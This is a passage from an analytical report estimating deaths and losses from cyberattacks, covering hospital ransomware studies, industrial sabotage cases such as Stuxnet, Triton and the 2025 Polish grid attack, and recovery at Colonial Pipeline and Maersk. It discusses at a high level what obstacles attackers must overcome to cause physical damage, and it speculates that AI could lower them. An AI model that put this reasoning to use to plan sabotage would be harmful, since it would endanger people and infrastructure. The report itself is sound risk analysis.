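The estimate has grown since 2023. The first version found an increase of 0.77 points, or 21%, using the main comparison group, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.07). SecureWorld (2024) reported the resulting toll as 42 to 67 deaths. For the final version, the researchers chose comparison hospitals that more closely matched the attacked ones, which may explain part of the change. This is a reasonable improvement, but it also shows that the size of the effect depends on which hospitals are used for comparison.

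The range of 69 to 76 deaths understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the choice between two comparison groups. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.27-point increase in the death rate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Dividing 69 deaths by 1.27% implies around 5,400 exposed patients, so even if the method is sound, the toll could be from about 20 to 115 deaths.

In the 2023 version, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths up to 30 days after the end of the hospital stay. This result is the hardest to reconcile with extra deaths, because if attacks killed people who would otherwise have recovered, that figure should rise too. Attacks may have partly changed where people died. With the computers down, a dying patient who would have gone to a hospice might have stayed on the ward. But more people die within the longer period, which makes an increase of one point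 harder to detect, so the missing rise does not show that the attacks killed nobody.

Other checks suggest the effect is real. The 2023 version found larger increases, of 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where hospitals had diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if disruption was killing people. In the final version, leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimates only to 1.15 and 1.26 points, although the 1.15-point estimate is no longer significant at the 5% level.

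Earlier and related studies are less useful for estimating deaths from cyberattacks. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had found up to 36 additional deaths per 10,000 heart attacks at hospitals that had suffered data breaches, but the researchers attributed the harm to security measures that hospitals introduced afterwards. Their breach data also included mishaps such as misplaced laptops.

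*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links WannaCry to a rise of 7.3 points in an index of deaths at affected English hospitals in 2017. If 100 on this index means the expected number of deaths, as is usual, that is 7.3% more deaths over the year. WannaCry disrupted hospitals for about a week, so deaths that week would have had to reach nearly five times the normal rate, which people would have noticed. The rise more likely came from other problems at the hospitals with vulnerable computers.

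No other team appears to have repeated the *Hacked to Pieces?* analysis. Straw and colleagues could not combine the studies in their review into one estimate, because some measured survival, others counted cancelled appointments, and many only described what had happened. In July 2026 the University of Minnesota announced a new project, led by Neprash, on rural hospitals and those serving poor patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

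The true toll is probably higher than the Medicare estimate, which leaves out younger people, members of private Medicare plans, patients who arrived after an attack had begun, and everyone outside the United States. The estimate also stops in 2021, and some harms, such as those from interrupted cancer treatment, take years to appear. Hospital records would also miss many deaths from attacks on other services, such as electricity or the payments and prescriptions that Change Healthcare handled.

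Still, 69 to 76 deaths over 74 attacks is about one per attack. The largest attack in the data hit 22 hospitals and, at the average rate, would have killed about ten Medicare patients who were already in hospital. Even if the full toll were ten times that, it would be far below the thousand deaths that would make a single attack a catastrophe.

### If patients had nowhere else to go

Hospitals treat 17–24% fewer patients during the first week of a ransomware attack, and numbers recover within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The 2023 version of the paper also found 26% fewer emergency patients arriving by ambulance. Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and the researchers found no significant rise in deaths among patients already there.

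*Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found a similar shift in California. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by as much as 7.1%, according to a news summary of the results, *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*.

A cyberattack on one hospital can also worsen care at neighbouring hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals next to an attacked one, where the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The sample may be very small, since one survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%. Diverting patients is also harder in rural areas, where the nearest working hospital was four to seven times further from an attacked hospital than in urban areas.

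Diverting patients to other hospitals works less well when more hospitals are attacked at once. Suppose a region has ten hospitals of equal size, and each one attacked sends away 20% of its patients. If one hospital is down, the other nine each get about 2% more patients. If five are down, the remaining five each get 20% more. If nine are down, the last one gets 180% more, which it could not handle, so most of those patients would have to stay at hospitals whose computers are not working.

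*Illustration: 100 hospitals at once.* The following calculation shows what the American estimate would imply for an attack on a whole region. It is not a forecast, and it assumes that:

1. Ransomware hits 100 hospitals on the same day and disrupts all of them for three weeks.
2. Each hospital has 33 traditional Medicare patients in bed at the start, the average that the study's figures imply, and admits another 64 a week because nobody can go elsewhere.
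3. Each of these patients becomes 1.3 percentage points more likely to die in hospital.
4. All other patients together account for as many extra deaths again.

The number of extra deaths among Medicare patients is then 100 × (33 + 3 × 64) × 0.013, or about 290. For all patients, the number is about 590.

The third assumption could be too high or too low. The 2023 version found an increase of only about 0.5 points for patients who arrived during the first week of an attack, though that figure is less reliable because hospitals change whom they admit. But the study measured the risk while neighbouring hospitals were relieving the pressure. No study shows how much higher the risk would be without them, so the last row of the table simply triples it.

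| Increase in the risk of dying in hospital | Extra deaths, Medicare patients | Extra deaths, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points for patients already there, 0.5 for later arrivals | 140 | 280 |
| 1.3 points for everyone | 290 | 590 |
| 3.9 points for everyone | 880 | 1,760 |

Only the last row passes a thousand deaths. With the original 1.3 points, an attack would have to disrupt about 170 hospitals to cause that many, nearly eight times as many hospitals as the largest attack in the data. Three weeks of full disruption is also pessimistic, since most hospitals would restore some systems sooner and staff could come in from other regions. Postponing planned operations would help less, because about 83% of the Medicare admissions in the study were unplanned.

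## Why physical damage is hard to cause by computer

Most of the losses and deaths counted so far came from attacks on IT, where staff can often restore the data from backups. An attacker who could reliably break machines could do lasting damage and kill people directly, because no backup can restore a burst tank or a wrecked turbine. Yet Lewis, in his 2020 commentary for CSIS, counted only a handful of attacks that had caused physical damage, and judged that most states and all non-state groups could not cause any.

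The usual explanation is that getting into a control system is far easier than destroying what it controls.

### From access to destruction

If a computer controls the heater under a pressurised tank at a chemical plant, an intruder who takes over the computer can probably stop production, because engineers design plants to stop when something goes wrong. Bursting the tank is much harder, because the intruder has to know how hot the contents must get, how quickly the pressure rises and what the operators will notice in the meantime. A skilled hacker may have none of this process knowledge.

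Process knowledge also transfers badly from one site to the next. Every copy of a given version of Windows is much the same, so one exploit can work on millions of machines. But engineers design each large plant for its site, combine equipment from different makers and decades, and keep adjusting it for years, so a plan for bursting one tank may not work on another.

Even with a good plan, an attacker has to get past protection that does not depend on the hijacked computer. Many plants have a separate safety controller with its own sensors, which cuts the heat when the pressure gets too high. If that fails, a spring-loaded valve opens, and it cannot be reprogrammed remotely. Electricity grids have protective relays, which disconnect a line or a transformer when the current becomes dangerous.

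Attackers also find it hard to practise. A failed attempt on the real plant may trip one of these protections, which halts production and brings in investigators. They can instead build a replica with the same equipment, but this takes money, space and sometimes machines that only governments can get.

Some disasters would require more dangerous material than the site holds. Lewis points out that poisoning a large river or lake would take more chemicals than most water companies keep on hand.

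### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, the fast-spinning machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Engineers had already produced physical effects with code in controlled tests, but Stuxnet did so "in the wild", as Adam Segal writes in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*.

The preparation behind Stuxnet fits this explanation. The worm took five years to develop, according to Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it at the Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges nearly identical to those it targeted.

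The security company Symantec estimated that the Stuxnet worm reached about 100,000 computers, but the worm's payload acted only on equipment set up like that at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Its makers chose this restriction, but a payload fitted so closely to one plant could not have wrecked thousands of others, however far the worm spread.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, used United Nations inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Sources disagree about how much this delayed Iran. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. In a 2013 RUSI Journal article, Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of any impact inconclusive and argued that Iran may have gained on balance.

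The attackers' desire to stay hidden probably also limited the damage. Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist who analysed the code, concluded that they could have wrecked many more machines at once but preferred slow wear that Iran would blame on faulty parts. An attacker who did not mind discovery could have done more harm on the first day, but would then have lost access.

In his 2013 article *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay used Stuxnet to argue that turning access into damage is so complicated that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people had assumed. He also argued that hacking slightly favours states that are already strong. Many writers at the time thought it favoured attackers and weak states. Lucas Kello, who debated Lindsay in *A Cyber Disagreement*, thinks that computer attacks widen the range of harm states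 can do short of war. Stuxnet fits both views, since it did a new kind of harm that very few states could have managed.

In the summary of a later talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay described Stuxnet as part of a series of campaigns spanning two decades. A history by Chris Morton likewise places it within a covert American campaign called Olympic Games, and links it to two other pieces of malware, Duqu and Flame. If the five years of work also yielded tools and knowledge for other operations, the next attack would have taken less effort.

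### Two failures: Kyiv and Saudi Arabia

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, hackers cut the power at a substation near Kyiv. They were from Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group that had caused the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. The substation had been carrying enough electricity for about 600,000 households, by Maschmeyer's estimate, but the grid company switched to manual control and restored full power within 75 minutes.

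The outage may not have been the attackers' main aim. Their malware could also disable protective relays, and the industrial security company Dragos concluded that this could have caused lasting damage. That function failed because the attackers had missed a quirk in how the equipment handled network addresses, so the equipment could not interpret their commands. They had spent a year preparing after their previous attack on the Ukrainian grid, and a realistic test would probably have exposed the mistake. Dragos also thought that damaging equipment this way "would be very difficult to do at scale". A coordinated attack on several sites might have caused a few days of outages.

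The intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 got further. Their malware, Triton, reached the plant's safety controllers. If they had disabled the controllers unnoticed, a later fault or a second act of sabotage could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Instead, the controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, first in June and again in August. Staff suspected an ordinary malfunction after the first shutdown, and investigators found the malware after the second. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

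Triton supports the explanation less strongly than it first appears to. The fail-safe design worked, because the controllers shut down the plant when they could no longer verify their own state. But the attackers had broken into the safety system that was meant to be independent, and they got a second attempt because nobody recognised the first. They were exposed only because they made a mistake. With more careful code, they might have left the plant with just its mechanical protection.

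### Molten steel and warm freezers

In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steelmakers. It published what looked like security-camera footage from one of them, Khuzestan Steel, in which workers leave the area before a machine spills molten steel and a fire breaks out. The company's chief executive said the company had foiled the attack, but the footage is good evidence of physical damage. The group, which many analysts link to Israel, said it had taken care to protect people. If the attackers deliberately waited until the workers had left, they understood the process and had firm control over it.

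A steelworks may also be an easier target than the imaginary tank. The metal is already hot enough to start a fire, so an attacker only has to send it to the wrong place. Process knowledge matters less when a plant's normal work already involves a dangerous condition than when an attacker has to create one. Even so, the visible damage was confined to one part of one plant.

Damage can also spread widely when many sites use simple, similar equipment. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Rodney Bosch, 2026) reports an attack that disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets. Food can spoil without anyone breaking a freezer, and supermarket refrigeration is much more standardised than a refinery, which may explain how one attack affected so many shops. But the cost per site is low. If every shop had lost €100,000 of food, the total would have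 been €70 million.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The security companies Dragos and ESET blamed the Russian group Sandworm, but CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a different Russian group. In July 2026, Britain and the European Union attributed the attack to the FSB, Russia's security service, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

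The attackers ruined controllers that let the grid operator monitor and command each wind and solar farm remotely, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation too, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the grid at the time.

A senior Polish minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, but the prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the system was never at risk. CERT Polska's analysis is closer to Tusk's account. The figure of 500,000 also matches the number of customers who get heat from the larger of the two plants, where security software blocked malware meant to wipe the computers.

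Dragos said the attackers had disabled key equipment "beyond repair", The Record reported. The published accounts describe ruined controllers and communication devices, not broken turbines or generators. Replacing a controller requires a spare part and a technician, so it takes longer than restoring a backup but much less time than rebuilding a turbine.

The attackers came closest to the machinery at the smaller heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. They explored its network for eleven days, then stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff at first blamed contractors doing maintenance. They began reloading the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customers lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds that attempts to reach some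 other devices failed, most likely because the attackers had not studied them well enough.

In eleven days the attackers managed to stop a turbine, but there is no sign that they could have broken it. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* says that such access could have caused real disruption if the attackers had known more about each site's configuration or had similar access to many more sites at once. The second possibility weakens the argument that physical damage is hard to cause because every installation is unique. Small energy sites often share the same configuration, which makes an attack repeatable, and CERT Polska believes the attackers had partly automated theirs. The automation was crude, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to the next ones in that part of the network.

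Suspected Iranian hackers took a small British generator offline for four days in July 2026, with no noticeable effect on the national supply (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The outage could have lasted four days because equipment was damaged or just because of cautious checks before restarting, and nobody has said publicly which it was.

### The subversive trilemma

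Maschmeyer has a general theory of why such attacks disappoint, which also covers attacks on data. He compares a hacker to a spy inside an enemy institution. Both secretly use a system that somebody else built, and both usually lose it on discovery. This limits three things:

- speed, the time from the start of an operation to its effects
- intensity, which combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are
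- control, over both the target system and the consequences

Studying an unfamiliar system takes time, and attackers who hurry make mistakes. Reaching more systems raises the chance that a victim will notice. Improving any one of speed, intensity and control therefore tends to reduce the other two, a tradeoff Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma.

He tested this on five Russian operations in Ukraine. He expected the limits to be weakest there, because the attackers were skilled, had years of practice and knew the Russian technology in many Ukrainian plants. The table gives his measurements. BadRabbit was malware that Russia released a few months after NotPetya.

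| Operation | Preparation | Number of targets | Severity for each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Low | High | Commission recovered within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | High | High | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | High | Highest | Power back in 75 minutes, damaging function failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Highest | Medium | Lasting loss of data, spread beyond the intended victims |
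| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Low | Low | Spread stayed under control |

The 2015 and 2016 grid attacks are the main evidence that more severe attacks take longer to prepare, but their preparation times depend on the start date chosen. Maschmeyer counts 31 months for the 2016 attack, starting in May 2014, when Sandworm began preparing the 2015 one. Counted from the 2015 attack, the second took only 12 months, although it was more ambitious. For NotPetya, he starts a new count in December 2016, even though the same group made it. The trilemma holds only if other things are equal, so it is compatible with attackers getting faster with practice, but this means that greater skill can loosen the trade-off.

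NotPetya also shows that the trilemma limits an attack's usefulness more than its harm. Russia gave up control and got a fast attack with an enormous number of victims. The collateral damage may have been a problem for Russia, but it counted toward the $10 billion in damage. A criminal or government that does not care who gets hurt can also give up control to get speed and scale.

Physical destruction is different, because an attacker needs control over the machine to do any harm. When Sandworm's commands failed in Kyiv, they damaged nothing. The other physical cases fit this pattern. Stuxnet's makers had fine control and spent five years on one plant. The steelworks attack caused severe but local damage. The attackers in Poland hit dozens of sites in a day but caused almost no loss of service.

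Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the theory's conclusion that cyber operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied, in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that states can use cyber operations in many settings, but that all such operations rely on secret exploitation and so face the same trade-offs. This exchange is mostly about what states gain from hacking rather than how much damage they can do.

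The more important objection here comes from Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026). In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, they accept that limits on speed, intensity and control have held attackers back, but attribute those limits to human labour. Analysts can study only so many targets, operators can write only so many exploits, and a team can run only so many campaigns at once. If so, automation could improve speed, intensity and control together.

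The argument is probably right about reconnaissance and programming, which someone or something else could do faster, but it does not apply to a relief valve. It is less convincing for discovery, because with more victims, more people might notice the attack, although a faster attacker gives each of them less time to do so.

Bahrami and colleagues also point out that Stuxnet was easier to carry out than a wartime attack would be, because nobody needed particular centrifuges to fail at a particular time. Their best example of a well-timed attack is the brief power cut in Caracas as American forces entered Venezuela. But that was a single operation by a much stronger attacker, which is the kind of success we would expect if Lindsay is right.

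### What the explanation rests on

Physical damage is hard to cause by computer partly because few people have the necessary expertise. In all five main cases, from Stuxnet to Poland, the known or suspected attacker is a state, as Lindsay would expect. But the expertise that is scarce is knowledge of the plant, which can come from sources other than a state. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used them to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. This is a counterexample to Lewis's claim that non-state attackers cannot cause physical damage at any level. If an AI system could give an outsider the knowledge that Boden had from his job, such attacks would become easier. How much easier would depend on whether the system could work out the details of a particular site, which no textbook contains.

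The time needed to prepare each attack limits how many sites attackers can hit more than it limits the damage they can do at any one site. Suppose a team needs 12 months to prepare an attack on one plant. Preparing attacks on 100 different plants would take 1,200 team-months, or 100 teams working for a year. If the plants share a design and each one after the first takes a tenth of the time, the total falls to about 131 team-months, roughly the work of 11 teams for a year. Automation could reduce the total further, and so could standardised equipment, even if attackers' tools stayed the same.

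Of the obstacles to physical damage, independent protection depends least on the attacker's skill, provided that it really is independent. A safety controller that an intruder can reach over the network, as in Saudi Arabia, is another computer to break into, whereas a mechanical valve cannot be reached that way.

Because an attacker needs all of these things at once, small improvements can compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker must understand the process, know the site, get past the protection and stay hidden long enough, and has an independent 50% chance of doing each. The attack then works about 6% of the time. If AI raised the first two chances to 90%, the attack would work about 20% of the time, and if it raised all four to 90%, about 66%. But if a mechanical device rules out a particular kind of damage, the chance of getting past the protection is zero, so the chance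 of causing that damage is also zero.

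## Why disruption has been short: manual operation, substitutes and repair

Attackers have rarely broken machines, so most victims have only had to get undamaged equipment running again. This reduces the number of days until restoration, which is one term of the loss formula. Another term, the share of lost business that nobody else replaces, has often been small because customers could use stocks or turn to another supplier. Where staff could work by hand, the loss per day was also lower.

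### Reversibility

In his 2024 article, Johansmeyer argues that an attack's reach matters far less than its physical impact. WannaCry infected computers in about 150 countries and, by his figures, cost $4 billion. Hurricane Ian mostly hit Florida and the Carolinas and cost about 25 times as much.

Johansmeyer's main example in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (2025) is Hurricane Ida, which wrecked 5,261 transformers, 26,000 spans of wire and more than 22,000 power poles. Crews had to bring new hardware to over 53,000 places. He adds that these places can be difficult to reach after a storm, because crews may have to clear debris first. He argues that repair work after a cyberattack is much more concentrated.

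In *What everyone misses when it comes to cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer describes reversibility as a spectrum, with nuclear weapons at the permanent end. He contrasts Colonial Pipeline, which was down for five days, with Ukrainian wind farms that had been out for months after physical damage. This comparison somewhat overstates how much longer physical damage takes to repair, since the wind farms were in a country at war, where repair is slow for other reasons too.

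Restoring a system also does not undo all the harm done while it was down, and nobody can take back stolen medical records. Recovering from a cyberattack can also require many repairs. NotPetya forced Maersk to reinstall about 49,000 servers and PCs, nearly as many as the poles, wires and transformers that Hurricane Ida destroyed. The more important difference is that technicians can copy one clean installation onto thousands of machines, whereas somebody has to manufacture and deliver every new pole.

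### Ukraine, December 2015: closing the breakers by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors within 30 minutes of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. At one distributor, Kyivoblenergo, the attackers disconnected 30 substations and 80,000 customers at about 3:30pm.

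They had also tried to slow the recovery by wiping control computers, ruining communication devices at substations and flooding a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. But field staff went to the substations, switched them to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo's customers all had power again by 18:56, and the other distributors restored power within six hours, according to SANS, a security training institute that analysed the attack.

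This worked partly because a breaker stays in whatever position someone leaves it. A grid whose control computers have failed normally keeps delivering power until something changes, and the SANS analyst had seen many such failures cause no outage. Each distributor also had its own field staff, which probably helped. Line crews already work for the utility that needs them, so this kind of manual fallback puts little strain on shared restoration capacity, such as the specialists who rebuild computer networks for many clients.

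Repairing the computers took much longer than restoring power. Two months after the attack, CISA reported that all three companies were still running under constrained operations. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the outage as low in scale and duration for the power system as a whole, though the companies probably saw it as critical. If a storm or a second attack had come during those two months, the companies would have had less automation to rely on.

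### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021: living off stocks

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021, its staff found that criminals had encrypted its office systems, and a control-room supervisor shut down the pipeline. The whole pipeline had previously been down only for a couple of hours around the start of 2000.

Investigators later found no evidence that the criminals had reached the OT, but the company could not rule this out for days. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 117-429*) that even a 1% chance of a compromised control system was reason enough to shut the pipeline down. The length of the shutdown therefore depended on how fast Colonial could check its systems and rebuild the critical ones.

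Colonial employees drove more than 29,000 miles along the company's 5,500-mile pipeline to look for physical damage. Others read pressure gauges in the field, because a line that stays under pressure restarts sooner. Colonial had good backups, but going through them took days. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, paid a $4.4 million ransom to have the decryption key as another option, though the key worked imperfectly. Fuel began to flow again on Wednesday afternoon, but seven finance systems were still being restored a month later.

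Colonial ran small sections of the pipeline by hand to ease the shortage. Managers discussed doing the same for the whole system but decided that repairing the computers would be quicker.

Meanwhile the East Coast had plenty of fuel in storage. It held 64.6 million barrels of gasoline at the end of April, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021). Colonial can carry 2.5 million barrels of all fuels a day, so the gasoline alone equalled about 26 days of the pipeline's flow at full capacity. The Lower Atlantic states, in the region that depends most on pipelines, held 23.8 million of those barrels, or nine and a half days' worth. Companies could not have used all of this, since they need to keep some fuel in their tanks and pipes, but the shutdown lasted only five days.

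Fuel could also reach the region through a smaller pipeline, by ship or by truck, and the federal government relaxed limits on truckers' driving time in 17 states. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie surveyed storage tanks in New York Harbor by helicopter on the Monday and found gasoline stocks down just 0.1% since the previous Thursday, though diesel and fuel oil stocks had fallen by 6%. East Coast refineries had raised their output by about 44,000 barrels a day, but that is less than 2% of what Colonial can carry, so stocks and imports must have mattered far more.

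Even so, more than 1,000 filling stations in the Southeast had reported running out of gasoline by Tuesday, which analysts blamed mainly on panic buying (Bussewitz, Amy and Calvan, 2021). By Wednesday, close to half or more of the stations in North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia were out (S&P Global, 2021). Blount told the senators that people had filled garbage bags with gasoline.

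A little hoarding can empty filling stations. If ten million drivers each buy seven gallons more than usual, they take an extra 70 million gallons. That is less than the 100 million gallons the Colonial pipeline normally moves in a day, but filling stations keep only a few days' supply. The extra fuel is still in drivers' tanks, so they buy less later. On 15 May, American gasoline demand was nearly 15% lower than a week earlier, according to Hart Energy.

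The shortage also outlasted the shutdown. Fuel travels through the pipeline at about five miles an hour, so it takes five days to cover 600 miles. Hart Energy reported that about 70% of stations in Washington, D.C. were still out of fuel after Colonial had resumed shipping at normal rates. Bussewitz and Tucker (2021) attributed long queues after the restart to delivery problems and to drivers buying more than they needed.

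Colonial is a mixed example of substitution. The region had enough fuel for five days, but frightened customers emptied the stations, which caused a sizeable part of the disruption. Blount also worried about how a longer shutdown would have affected airports, which get much of their jet fuel from the pipeline.

### A British power plant, July 2026: spare capacity

The British generator that suspected Iranian hackers took offline for four days in July 2026 was small. The Financial Times called it a peaker plant, one that runs only when the grid needs extra power, according to *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026). Britain has dozens of these plants, and many run for only a few hours a week. One that runs five hours a week would lose about three hours of generation in four days, which other plants could easily cover. This fits the government's statement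 that "at no point was there a risk to the wider energy system".

Nobody needed the plant that week, so its owner could take its time, and the four days are weak evidence of how fast a more important plant would recover. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz that four days could count as quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

Peaker plants are themselves substitutes, because grid operators run them when demand is high or another plant fails. If attackers disabled dozens of them in summer, customers might notice nothing, but the same attack on a cold, windless evening could leave the grid short of power.

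### Maersk, June 2017: rebuilding from a surviving copy

NotPetya hit Maersk on 27 June 2017. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in its Copenhagen office still worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025), a report on a talk by Adam Banks, the company's former security chief. Ports could not accept new arrivals, and customers did not know where their cargo was.

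Maersk began taking online bookings again on the Friday, three days after the attack. By Sunday all its terminals were operating, and Fortune (2017) reported that client-facing operations returned to normal on Monday. Staff were still reinstalling 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, which took ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, said a rebuild of this kind would normally take at least six months. He also said volume fell by only 20% while the company operated essentially without IT, Supply Chain Dive reported. Banks says Maersk needed three months to be fully back online.

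Much of the speed of Maersk's recovery came from outside help. Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 people to support an internal team of 2,000, and companies that the worm had missed lent Maersk their cloud engineers. Deloitte staff in Britain, the Netherlands and India checked the security of more than 1,200 rebuilt servers in ten days. Sales staff learned to set up PCs so that the technicians could do harder work. Even so, the first plan for distributing the new software required more USB sticks than the shops had in stock. Maersk would have got less help if thousands of other large companies had needed it that week.

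Maersk was also lucky. A Windows network relies on domain controllers, servers that hold the list of user accounts and check who may log in. Maersk had about 150 and no separate backup of them, according to The Cipher Brief. Domain controllers copy their data to one another, which protects a company if one breaks but not if a worm reaches all of them. Only one survived, because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The Cipher Brief, like the best-known version of the story, places it in Ghana, but Banks says it was in Lagos, Nigeria. Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect the hard drive.

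Banks estimates that this drive saved as much as four weeks. Maersk lost about two days' worth of normal business over ten days with volume down 20%. If the rebuild had taken four weeks longer, or 38 days, Maersk would have lost more than seven and a half days' worth at the same rate, and staff might not have kept up the improvised work for that long. An accident shortened Maersk's repair, much as the accidental kill switch in WannaCry limited how many computers that worm hit.

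Fast recovery was expensive as well. Banks puts the cost of the attack and the recovery at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

In the three larger cases, service returned well before the computer systems did:

| Attack | Main service back | Systems fully restored | What kept the disruption short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 3–6 hours | After more than two months | Staff closing breakers by hand |
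| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 5 days | After more than a month | Stocks, imports, backups |
| British power plant, 2026 | 4 days | Not public | Other power plants |
| Maersk, 2017 | About 6 days | 3 months | Improvised work, borrowed staff, one surviving server |

The second column is the better guide to economic loss, and it is what people usually mean when they call cyberattacks short. But the third column shows how long a victim stays weakened, which matters if attackers come back.

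### Change Healthcare, February 2024: few substitutes

The attack on Change Healthcare fits this pattern least well. The company, owned by UnitedHealth, runs a clearing house that passes claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurers, and passes payments back. After criminals attacked it with ransomware in February 2024, UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare's systems, and thousands of health care providers lost their usual way of getting paid. Most pharmacies could process claims again within a few weeks, but the clearing house did not return to full service until November.

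The attackers had not broken any machinery, so in Johansmeyer's terms the damage was reversible. It still lasted for months, because neither rivals nor manual work could fully replace the clearing house. Other clearing houses existed, but a hospital cannot easily switch to one, because it has to connect its billing software to the new system and register with the insurers it bills. A small practice with a few patients a day could manage by sending claims on paper or through insurers' websites, but a hospital with thousands of claims a week could not.

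Providers got through this period largely on borrowed money. UnitedHealth advanced them billions of dollars, and Medicare paid some of them early. Since most doctors kept treating patients, much of the harm was late payments and extra paperwork, although some patients had trouble getting their medicines. The attack disrupted many organisations for a long time, but the loss per victim per day was fairly low.

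Cash is a buffer here, as fuel stocks were for Colonial. A clinic with enough money for 30 days of wages may lose little if payments arrive 20 days late, but it may close if they arrive 60 days late. The loss formula uses an average loss per day, which can rise steeply once such buffers run out. Suppose a firm loses 10% of its output each day for the first ten days, while it still has stocks and its staff can work overtime, and 60% each day after that. It would lose one day's output in a ten-day outage and 13 days' output in a 30-day outage, so tripling the duration would multiply the loss by 13.

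Most recorded attacks ended before the buffers ran out, so their cost per day may be a poor guide to the daily cost of a longer disruption. A long stoppage can happen even when no machinery is broken, as when Jaguar Land Rover went five weeks without production in 2025. A modern car factory needs its computers to order parts and track vehicles, and it cannot do this on paper for long.

### Where the limits are eroding

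Companies can fall back on manual operation only if they have people who know how to do it. Blount told the senators that many of the people who once ran Colonial and similar infrastructure by hand "are retiring or they are gone". Colonial could operate small sections manually in 2021 because it still had the last of those workers. Unless companies train replacements, the same attack in ten years would leave them with fewer options, even if the attackers were no more capable.

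Recovery also needs equipment that people can operate by hand. SANS warned in its analysis of the Ukrainian attack that utilities more reliant on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually. Remote control saves money because a utility no longer needs staff near every substation, but such staff restored the power in Ukraine. The tools for organising a recovery also increasingly depend on the networks under attack. At Maersk, the internet-based phones stopped working, and the index of the company's backups was on an infected server.

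These two trends depend partly on choices organisations make. SANS and E-ISAC advised utilities to stock spare devices, arrange help from other utilities, practise rebuilding their computers from scratch and prepare to run the grid as separate islands. Johansmeyer likewise concludes that, because damage can be reversed, organisations should invest in recovery as well as prevention. The speed of repair depends on how much organisations have spent on it beforehand, which makes reversibility look less like a natural limit on damage.

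Substitutes disappear when a whole sector uses the same supplier. A hospital whose own billing system fails can get help from a neighbour, but the neighbour can't help much if both depend on Change Healthcare. American car dealers had the same problem with CDK in 2024. As with cloud providers, sharing a supplier may reduce ordinary losses but make extreme ones more likely.

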